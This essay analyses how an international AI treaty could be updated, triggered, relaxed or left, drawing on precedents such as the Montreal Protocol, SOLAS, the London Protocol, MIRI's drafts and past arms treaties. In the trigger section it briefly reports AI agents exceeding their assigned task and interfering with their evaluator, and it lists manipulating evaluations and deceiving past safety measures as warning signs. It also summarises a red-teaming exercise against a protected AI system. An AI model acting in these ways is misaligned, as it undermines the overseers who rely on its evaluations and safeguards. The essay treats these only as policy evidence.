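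In London on 29 June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used both procedures, adjustment and amendment. The adjustments turned the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. They took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and several other chemicals, entered into force 17 months later, and only for the countries that had ratified it. In November 1992 the parties brought the CFC deadline forward from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that these adjustments bound every party from September 1993.

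Within five years of signing, industrialised countries went from promising to halve their use of five chemicals to promising to stop using them, and no parliament had to ratify the change. Companies made this easier by finding substitutes faster than most people had expected.

The procedure is still slow by the standards of AI. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that adjustments the parties adopted on 7 December 1995 mostly took effect on 5 August 1996. Including the six months' notice before adoption, the process took 14 months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers could do 3.6 times as much with the same capped compute by the end of that period, and if it grows sixfold, eight times as much. An AI treaty could copy the ozone procedure with shorter deadlines, but governments would have less time to work out how a proposal would affect them.

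The weakness of this approach is that parties can adjust limits on what a treaty already covers by vote, but must ratify an amendment to add anything new. When industry replaced CFCs, it turned partly to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. The Montreal Protocol did not list HFCs, so the parties needed an amendment. They adopted it in Kigali in October 2016, and the US Senate approved it only in September 2022. AI developers could make a similar switch. Suppose the parties could lower a cap on training compute by vote, but the treaty did not cover the compute a model uses to work through a problem after training. They would have to ratify an amendment as soon as progress came to depend on that compute.

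The 1987 Montreal Protocol only froze the use of halons, but listing them meant that governments could tighten the limit later through adjustments. Two rounds of adjustments turned the freeze into a phase-out by 1994. The drafters of an AI treaty could likewise list several inputs from the start, including compute used after training, and set some limits too high to restrict anyone at first. Governments would probably realize that these limits were meant to be tightened later, but loose limits are easier to accept than tight ones.

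### Silence as consent

Shipping regulators switched to tacit acceptance after the ordinary amendment procedure failed. Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it could enter into force. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances.

The 1974 version reversed the rule for most of its technical annex. After governments adopt a change, they have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The change takes effect six months after that period ends, unless more than a third of the parties, or parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage, have objected. A government that objects in time is not bound by the change.

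Treating silence as acceptance works because most governments do nothing about most technical rules. Suppose all 90 parties to a treaty favour a change, but only half of them complete the paperwork within five years. The change fails if two-thirds must accept it in that time, but passes if blocking it requires objections from a third.

The rules on ship and port security are an example of what this makes possible. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted protection against terrorists using ships as weapons. A conference in London adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code on 12 December 2002. The deadline for objections passed on 1 January 2004, and the code took effect on 1 July 2004. Ships needed security plans and a way to send a silent alarm, and ports had to assess their weaknesses and control who came in.

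That was a large new duty, and part of it applied on land. The governments that agreed in 1974 to let safety rules change without each government's explicit consent were thinking of things like lifeboats and fire doors, and probably not of fences around container terminals. People who worry about where such a procedure might lead can cite this case, as can people who want a treaty that can respond to a shock within three years.

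### Adding a fast procedure later

The closest precedent for amending a treaty to cover techniques that do not exist yet comes from the 1996 London Protocol, which regulates dumping at sea. In July 2012, a private project spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off Canada to feed plankton, which was meant to absorb carbon dioxide and help salmon. On 18 October 2013, the protocol's parties adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale interference with natural processes in the sea, for example to counter climate change.

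The amendment is well designed. A new article forbids placing matter in the sea for any geoengineering technique listed in a new annex, unless the listing says that parties may issue permits for it. So far the annex lists only ocean fertilisation, the technique from 2012, which parties may permit only for genuine research. When someone invents another technique, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can add it to the annex. The addition binds every party after 100 days, except those that declare in time that they cannot accept it.

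The amendment was still not in force by 2025. It changes the protocol's articles, so two-thirds of the parties must accept it before it takes effect, and fewer than ten of the more than 50 parties had done so after 12 years. In 2022 the parties chose four more techniques to review, including brightening clouds over the sea and adding alkaline minerals to the water, but the annex where they would be listed is not in force.

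On 2 November 2006 the parties to the same protocol used its fast procedure to amend an annex so that countries could store carbon dioxide under the seabed. The change took effect 100 days later, on 10 February 2007. In October 2009 they amended an article so that countries could also export carbon dioxide for storage. Ten years later that amendment still had too few acceptances to take effect, so the parties let willing states apply it provisionally. The slower procedure for amending articles probably contributed to the delay, though lack of interest may have too, since few countries had any carbon dioxide to export in 2009.

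An AI treaty has to include the fast procedure in its original text. Governments that want to add one later have to use the slow procedure to do so, and they may lose interest before it is finished.

### Framework conventions for AI

The ozone treaties are also the best example of a framework convention working, but perhaps a misleading one, because protocols to some other conventions took much longer to enter into force. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, compare these delays for several conventions. The Montreal Protocol entered into force within months of the Vienna Convention. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate change convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took 10 and 21 years.

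The two legal scholars still favour a framework convention for AI. Without one, they expect that the United States and its allies might write a treaty on model safety, while China might lead the excluded countries towards another that puts more emphasis on sharing benefits. A broad convention could include both groups while they argue over details. It would also postpone specific rules until people know more, which is one answer to the Collingridge dilemma.

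Villalobos and Maas take seriously an objection to framework conventions from the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states settle for a framework because they are deadlocked, and that they will still be deadlocked when they turn to the protocols. Some governments also treat a vague duty as the most they have to do. So Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid. Where states already agree, the convention would contain precise duties and a way to check compliance from the first day. The rest could wait for protocols, but the convention would list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. They would also link compliance to economic benefits such as access to markets.

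The ozone record supports the deadlines, since the Vienna resolution named a year for the next agreement and negotiators met it. The case for the hybrid is less clear. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, one precedent, set detailed rules for transport and left liability to a protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, and it was still not in force 25 years later. It is also unclear how much states agree on. Villalobos and Maas cite United Nations resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but governments can vote for those words and still disagree about whether any given system fits them. The scholars' example of a precise duty is a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, and states would immediately disagree about how far ahead a system must plan to be banned.

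Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, make nearly the opposite choice. They want a thin convention that states can sign quickly, with an objective, some principles and a conference of the parties, and suggest leaving most other institutions to the protocols. They sketch nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing the profits of AI to its military use. The first would deal with threats to public safety and sort AI systems into four tiers:

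- Systems with negligible global risk need no international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk need a licence that meets common standards.
- Systems with tolerable risk may exist only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody may build systems with unacceptable risk until better safeguards exist.

This design needs less updating than a compute cap because the boundaries between its tiers are levels of risk, which do not go out of date when algorithms improve. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare these boundaries to the rule in nuclear power that severe damage to a reactor core should typically have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year. Governments would decide once how much risk to accept, and scientists would continue to assess which systems exceed that level.

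However, a state that would have fought over an amendment can instead fight over the risk assessment of each system, and nobody can yet quantify an AI model's risk with any confidence. Moving a model from the second tier to the third would also take it away from the company that built it, which is a more serious consequence than most annex changes have had.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only one of these that governments have signed, is among the harder ones to update. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member states, must approve an amendment, and then every party must accept it before it takes effect, so one slow parliament can delay it for everyone. Countries outside the organisation, such as the United States and Japan, have no vote in the committee, although as parties they could refuse an amendment.

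Broad wording makes up for some of this, since a duty to protect human rights can apply to kinds of AI nobody had thought of in 2024. It does not help with subjects the convention leaves out. The newsletter article *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* lists exceptions for national security, defence, and research on systems not yet in general use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Much of a frontier model's training and testing therefore happens before the convention applies to it. Villalobos and Maas make similar criticisms and suspect the convention will adapt less well over time.

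For now the question is theoretical, because in the autumn of 2026 the convention was still four ratifications short of entering into force.

### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's researchers have drafted two very different rules for changing an AI treaty. The draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an agency with a 15-member executive council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to states elected for two-year terms. Under Article III, the agency's secretariat proposes changes to technical definitions, including the compute thresholds. The council tries to reach consensus, and if it hasn't after 24 hours, it decides by majority vote.

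Ten of the council's 15 members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could change the cap for every party. Even with all 15 members present, the ten elected states could outvote the five permanent members, including the United States and China. It is hard to imagine either country signing a treaty with these rules.

Article IV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* oddly requires a two-thirds council vote to exempt a single medical model from the cap, but only a simple majority to raise the cap for everyone. The draft's writers call it an illustration and say they are "not well-versed in international law," so this may just be an oversight.

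The main text is much harder to change. Article XIV in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires all parties to accept an amendment, although one that the council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days. This tacit acceptance would let a change pass even if some governments were slow to respond, but any one country could still block it.

The agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 has no majority voting. Its executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and every decision needs both of them. Either can also veto what the technical body does. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects who holds power over AI, and that requiring fewer governments to approve a change allows a faster response.

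The two governments on the council have little reason to worry about unseen rules, because no new rule can last without their consent. Every other party would be worse off than under the first draft. Amendments to the main text take effect when the council's members agree, and nobody else has to ratify them. Other parties may suggest changes, but the council does not have to adopt them. A country like India or France would be signing a treaty that two foreign governments could rewrite, unless it first negotiated its own seat on the council, which Scher and colleagues leave open to more members.

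Both drafts let the director-general immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the two-member version, a disagreement would restore the old rule, so a government whose companies benefit from a looser cap could bring it back by withholding approval.

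Ordinary changes have a different default. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a technical body that updates definitions subject to the council's veto, which is close to tacit acceptance between two states. An urgent change would therefore be easier to stop than a routine one. Drafters could fix this by letting an emergency change stand until a council member vetoes it, but that would give the director-general more power, and the two governments might then choose someone less willing to use it.

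Scher and colleagues defend consensus partly because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. But consensus makes tightening the limits just as difficult, and a compute cap gets looser even if nobody changes it. A rule that really protected the limit would make the cap easier to lower than to raise. For example, lowering it might require only a majority of an enlarged council, while raising it would require consensus. The governments with the most to lose from a lower cap would dislike this.

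The researchers also mention that they could add the Chemical Weapons Convention's simpler procedure for technical changes. Under that procedure, the council's recommendation stands if no party objects within 90 days. An objection sends it to the conference of all parties, where it can still pass. The parties used this procedure to add the Novichok entries, which took effect 180 days after the official notice. One objection can therefore delay a change but not block it, which seems a better compromise than either of MIRI's versions.

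### Accepting rules in advance

One objection to all the faster procedures is that a government that joins agrees to obey rules it has not seen. Voters may never have had a chance to reject those rules, and in many countries it is doubtful whether a government can give an international body the power to make them.

In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The judges treated the decisions as political commitments, partly because giving them the force of law would have raised serious constitutional questions about letting an international body make American rules. Adjustments to the protocol have had a stronger legal basis because Congress, when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, instructed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out of ozone-depleting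 chemicals if the parties changed the protocol to require it.

An AI treaty would need matching national laws of this kind. If a regulator needed a new act of parliament to enforce a lower threshold, the parties would lose most of the time they had saved by not negotiating a new treaty. The emergency power over research raises a harder problem, because it could make a legal project illegal overnight. Few legislatures would let a foreign official make that decision, at least if scientists could be prosecuted for continuing their work.

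One reply is to let states opt out, as the shipping convention does. This works less well the more damage a single state can do by opting out. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway objected within the time allowed, so the moratorium does not bind it, and it has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993. The moratorium still protects most whales from most countries. A compute cap that exempted the United States or China in the same way would protect very little, because the exempt country could train the models that everyone else had given up. Opt-outs make more sense for rules on reporting formats or security standards, where one country's absence is only an inconvenience.

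States can also discourage opting out. A shipowner whose government has objected to a safety rule still has to satisfy inspectors in the ports where the ship calls. For AI, access to advanced chips could serve the same purpose as access to ports. This is roughly what Villalobos and Maas mean when they suggest making benefits depend on compliance.

Another reply is to weight the votes so that no important state is outvoted on something vital. The ozone parties originally required those in favour to represent half of all consumption, which protected the big users of CFCs. In 1990 they replaced this rule with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, as the amendment text from UNEP shows. The old weights would not have lasted well anyway, because the protocol was driving consumption in industrialised countries towards zero, which would have shrunk their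 voting weight too.

A compute treaty would have this problem from the start. By most estimates, the United States hosts most of the world's AI computing power, so a 50% rule based on compute would give it a veto by itself. It would gradually lose that veto as other countries built data centres or the treaty's limits took effect. Weighted voting can also give unexpected countries a large say. Shipping tonnage counts toward the country where a ship is registered, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of it, mostly for owners who live elsewhere. If an AI treaty counted chips by location, a small country with cheap electricity and low taxes could gain a large share of the votes. Requiring separate majorities of countries with frontier developers and countries without them would be more stable, and would give the second group a protection that MIRI's later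 draft does not.

The most direct reply is to limit what the fast procedure can change. The ozone parties can vote to tighten the schedule for a listed chemical, but they cannot add a new chemical that way. An AI treaty could let its council move the training cap anywhere between 10^24 and 10^22 operations, and require ratification for anything lower. Before signing, a government would then know the strictest cap the council could impose, though not when. With efficiency growing three- to sixfold a year, that range would last only a few years before governments had to ratify a new one.

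Research restrictions are harder to limit in this way because a list of forbidden subjects has no obvious end. Drafters could specify which fields the list may cover, such as methods for training across many small sites. They could also make each new entry expire unless governments renew it, which is the part of MIRI's 30-day rule most worth keeping.

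## Triggers, time limits and exit

Some treaty provisions depend on a date, such as a list entry that expires unless governments renew it. But nobody can predict when some of the events that matter most for AI will happen, such as the development of the first model able to help a beginner make a pandemic virus. Drafters have therefore also proposed trigger clauses, under which agreed duties begin when a specified event or measurement occurs. A relaxation condition specifies when the parties may loosen a restriction, and a withdrawal clause specifies when a party may leave the treaty.

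Trigger clauses can help governments that disagree about the danger to sign the same treaty. A government that thinks dangerous AI is decades away can promise to stop at the first sign of it, because it expects the promise not to restrict it for decades. A government that expects the sign next year gets a commitment that the other government would refuse to put into effect today.

### Two proposals for triggers

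*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with two triggers. The first applies when a developer trains a model above a compute threshold. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set and revise this threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would test any model above it at intervals during development, with more access to the model's inner workings than ordinary users have. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

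The second trigger is a judgement by the institutes that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction. The parties must then make sure its development pauses. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. The three researchers would not exempt an international laboratory either.

The provisions require a developer to convince the institutes that its model is safe enough, but a pause begins only when the institutes determine that it isn't. With today's tests, an institute will often be unsure, and the provisions do not say what happens then. They also do not say how long a pause lasts or what would end it. Because a pause applies only to the model in question, a rival's similar project could continue until it failed its own test.

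In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it should advance. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. She does not expect Washington and Beijing to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military AI, but neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or speed up the development of its successors.

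Under Wagman's proposal, developers would slow or pause certain steps that the parties had specified beforehand if signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Possible signs include rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual jumps in computing use, and development practices that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing. She accepts that verification will never be perfect, and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

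*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) takes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model for AI. The FATF is not based on a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls on illicit finance, which makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business there and often persuades the governments to change their laws. But the FATF has never listed the United States or China, and an AI pact would need to be able to restrain both.

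### Late warnings

A trigger has to allow for delay. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every *d* months, institutes test for it every *m* months, and governments need *s* months to act on a bad result. After the ability passes the trigger, it can grow by a factor of up to

2^((*m* + *s*)/*d*)

before anyone stops work. With a doubling time of four months, quarterly tests and three months to act, the factor is 2.8. The parties would have to set the trigger at about 35% of the level they consider dangerous.

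The delay may be longer than three months. The World Health Organization reported the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. With a delay that long, the trigger would have to be set at about 27%. A trigger that low would also stop some harmless models, which would make governments that doubt the danger less likely to accept it.

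The calculation assumes smooth growth. Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a pause, partly because developers might overshoot a dangerous level with little warning.

The compute trigger in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty partly answers this objection, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. Warning signs from incidents can come much later. Wagman mentions the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

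The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours, as in aviation and nuclear power. Such a deadline helps only if the company already understands what has happened.

### Disputed measurements

Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but there is no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). To use such thresholds in a treaty, governments would have to agree on a benchmark and trust each other's results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that the tests requiring the most access may be possible only in the developer's home country, because of security clearances. In that case, the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's finding that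 a Chinese model is safe, and China would have to do the same for American models.

Even if two institutes could test every model, the parties would need a rule for when the institutes disagree. Suppose each institute independently flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one flag is enough for a pause, 96% of dangerous models would be paused, but so would 19% of safe ones. Requiring two flags would reduce the share of safe models paused to 1% but would miss 36% of dangerous ones.

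Each country's institute would be under pressure to flag the other country's models and clear its own. If one institute's flag were enough to trigger a pause, either government could halt the other's industry, but if both institutes had to agree, either government could protect its own. A compromise would be a short automatic pause after one flag, while both institutes repeat the test together. The treaty would still need a rule for an inconclusive second test.

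A very precise trigger can prevent some disputes, but it can also miss the event it was meant for. In 2017 the World Bank issued bonds that would release money to poor countries in a pandemic. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people but only a handful across the border, so the bonds paid nothing.

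Triggers work better when the event is public and hard to dispute. The London Naval Treaty of March 1936 limited the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington Naval Treaty did not accept the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships. Britain felt unable to wait for the deadline and had already ordered 14-inch guns.

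Some incidents that GCSP would have companies report, such as a harmful cyberattack by an AI system, are public enough to serve as triggers of this kind. Others, such as an AI system using deception to get past safety measures, would lead to the same disputes as test scores.

### Avoiding the trigger

Developers who know where a trigger is can stay just short of it. The Washington treaty of 1922 strictly limited the number of capital ships, which it defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. All five parties then built cruisers close to both limits. An AI company could likewise stop a training run just below a compute threshold and use more compute when the model answers questions.

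Test results are even easier to avoid, because a developer can simply not look very hard for dangerous abilities. Suppose a pause would cost the developer *K*, and inspectors discover concealment with probability *q*. A developer they catch suffers the pause plus a penalty *F*. Hiding a bad result then pays when *q*(*K* + *F*) < *K*, so to deter it the penalty must be at least

*F* = *K*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

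If inspectors discover one violation in four, the penalty has to be three times the cost of the pause to deter violations. For a company that expects a pause to end its lead permanently, that cost could be most of the company's value, and it could not pay a fine three times as large. Better detection or criminal liability for managers would probably be a stronger deterrent than a bigger fine.

The pause could also apply to every comparable project, so that a developer that reports a danger does not lose ground to its rivals. But this would give companies that are behind a reason to set off the trigger deliberately or exaggerate their findings.

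### A fishing ban before the fishing

States can restrict an activity first and lift the restriction when they know more, so that they do not have to detect danger in time to act. The Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean takes this approach to fishing in about 2.8 million square kilometres around the North Pole. Thick ice had kept fishing fleets out, but by the 2010s parts of the area were open water in summer.

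In October 2018, nine states and the European Union signed an agreement in Greenland on fishing in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean. It entered into force on 25 June 2021. The parties include the five countries with coasts on the Arctic Ocean, among them Russia and the United States, and major fishing powers such as China, Japan and South Korea. No party may let its ships fish commercially in these high seas until a fisheries organisation has adopted rules for managing the stocks or the parties have agreed on interim rules.

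The ban lasts for an initial 16 years, until June 2037, and then continues for five years at a time unless a party formally objects. The parties had two years to set up a joint programme of research and monitoring. They meet at least every two years to review what scientists have learned and decide whether to start negotiating a permanent fisheries organisation. Exploratory fishing is allowed, but only under rules the parties have agreed.

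Under this design, the fishing ban continues by default, and a government that wants it to end has to object openly.

Some of the parties had already seen a fishery collapse before governments agreed on joint rules for it. In the 1980s, fleets from several countries fished for pollock in international waters in the Bering Sea, catching more than a million tonnes in the best years. The stock collapsed in the early 1990s, and the governments did not agree on rules until 1994. Commercial fishing there has not resumed.

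The Arctic agreement is much weaker evidence that states would accept a similar limit on AI. Nobody had found commercial fish stocks in the area or built a business there, and a country that cheated would gain some fish but no power over its rivals. Its ships would also be fairly easy to spot. Joint research is easier for fisheries too, because fish surveys do not usually give anyone a military advantage, while AI safety research can also make AI more capable. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the automatic extensions, but they would need a first term much shorter than 16 years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would grow about 43-million-fold in that time.

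### Deciding when to lift restrictions

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, asks in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* how the parties to a compute cap would decide to raise it. He compares eight treaty regimes:

- the START treaties on strategic nuclear weapons
- the Washington Naval Treaty
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
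- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Paris Agreement
- the ozone treaties

Finke finds that none of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

He judges possible conditions for relaxing a treaty by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the risk has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper, and verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met. It should also preserve the parties' sovereignty, including a plausible way out if they change their minds, and have a good precedent. For governments that fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, he ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

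The table gives his ratings of seven types of condition, with the criteria in that order.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
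| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but he says it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. He warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could stage an incident. One database he cites counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, so a condition that required zero incidents might never be met.

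As a condition for relaxing a treaty's cap, progress in preparedness, which covers both technical safety and society's readiness, scores highest on accuracy but is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened a public challenge, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, the parties would have raised the cap because of a finding that public testing soon overturned.

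Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Other conditions for lifting the limits might include a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a global AI project that proceeds cautiously under monitoring. Finke warns that if a treaty required a particular state to join the project, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out.

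Finke recommends applying the cap from the first day and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke takes the idea of postponing the difficult part from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, although that convention postponed the restrictions themselves.

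The weakness of this plan is that a government that wanted the cap gone could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke also notes that developers who expect a time limit to expire can prepare to expand as soon as it does. Automatic extensions like those in the Arctic agreement would still let a government end the treaty, but it would have to object formally instead of letting time run out.

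A deadline can also give weaker parties more bargaining power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-armed states, required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. Before the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, those without nuclear weapons obtained several political commitments, including a promise to finish negotiating a complete nuclear test ban by 1996.

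Scher and colleagues prefer a treaty of unlimited duration with a review conference every three years. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. Because their proposed council would decide by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

### Why four months' notice

Finke would let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. His example is a country outside the treaty that was well behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The parties need enough time to free themselves from the cap and stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take 12. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that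 Koremenos and a colleague analysed.

The estimate allows no time for anyone to discover the construction site, but the newcomer would also need time to train its model after finishing the building. If construction becomes faster, four months may be too long. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

A short notice period carries a different risk if the departing party is a leader in AI. The United States or China would already have the data centres, so it could prepare during the four months and start a large training run the day after it left. The other parties would have only those four months to respond. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, mainly to protect the countries that stay. During that time, the departing state would have to disable or hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment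 for making advanced chips.

### "Extraordinary events"

The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 gave later treaties their standard withdrawal clause. A party may leave "if it decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its country's supreme interests. This wording leaves the judgement to the party that wants to leave. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawing party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are.

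North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held evidence of undeclared plutonium production. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, citing the IAEA's conduct and American military exercises with South Korea. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

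On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would leave the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period ten years earlier. Other governments thought a new three-month period had to begin, and some do not recognise the withdrawal at all. The treaty's parties have never formally settled the question. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal.

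The notice period in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave diplomats time to prevent North Korea's withdrawal in 1993. It failed in 2003, when North Korea was determined to leave and no government could stop it. The legal dispute that followed did not keep the country from building a weapon.

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, followed the rules more closely. The United States gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002. In its diplomatic note, it said that weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles were spreading to other states, and that some states and terrorist groups were interested in using such weapons. President George W. Bush said the treaty kept his government from developing defences against these weapons. Russia called the decision a mistake and, the day after it took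 effect, declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty.

The events described in the American note formed a trend over many years. If a gradual spread of missiles counts as extraordinary, almost any advance in AI could too, including the kind an anticipatory treaty is designed for.

Parties can sometimes leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 allows this if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In rare cases, a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee can also justify leaving. Finke suggests that a state outside the treaty catching up in AI might qualify. But drafters who write detailed rules for future progress show that they foresaw it. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a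 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams, partly because advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen.

### The end of the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited the number, size and guns of their largest warships, and allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Article XXI called for a conference about eight years after the treaty took effect to consider whether technical and scientific developments required changes to it.

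The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no clause allowing a party to withdraw because of extraordinary events. Under Article XXIII, notice from any party would end the treaty for all five two years later, but not before 31 December 1936. Japan, which wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States, gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. The limits expired on 31 December 1936.

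Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause when there is no outside competitor. He describes Japan as giving notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty lasted less than 15 years from signature. The treaty does support his argument to some extent, since none of the five parties formally left during the guaranteed term. But Japan ended it as soon as the terms allowed. Before Japan gave notice, its navy had begun designing the *Yamato* class, battleships nearly twice the size the treaty permitted, and it laid down the first in November 1937. This supports Finke's warning that parties may prepare for a limit's expiry while it still applies.

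The Paris Agreement barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years in force. The United States gave notice on the first possible day, 4 November 2019. A waiting period can outlast a government that wants to withdraw, but it doesn't stop one that is still in power when the period ends.

Scher and colleagues would deter withdrawal with force if necessary. A state that left would still face sabotage or military attack if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and mention physical measures such as giving the United States and China switches to disable each other's AI chips, or placing important data centres in other countries. A government that feared being trapped might refuse to sign, or might sign and hide some chips.

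## Scientific panels and international research authorities

Compute caps, triggers and relaxation conditions depend on someone telling a treaty's parties what the technology can do now and what it will probably do next. An advisory panel does this by reading other people's research, while a research authority works on the technology itself so that it can find new dangers as early as anyone else.

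### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. One panel covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ultraviolet light, and a third the cost and availability of substitutes. The panels can't change the rules, but they report to governments that can do so by an adjustment vote.

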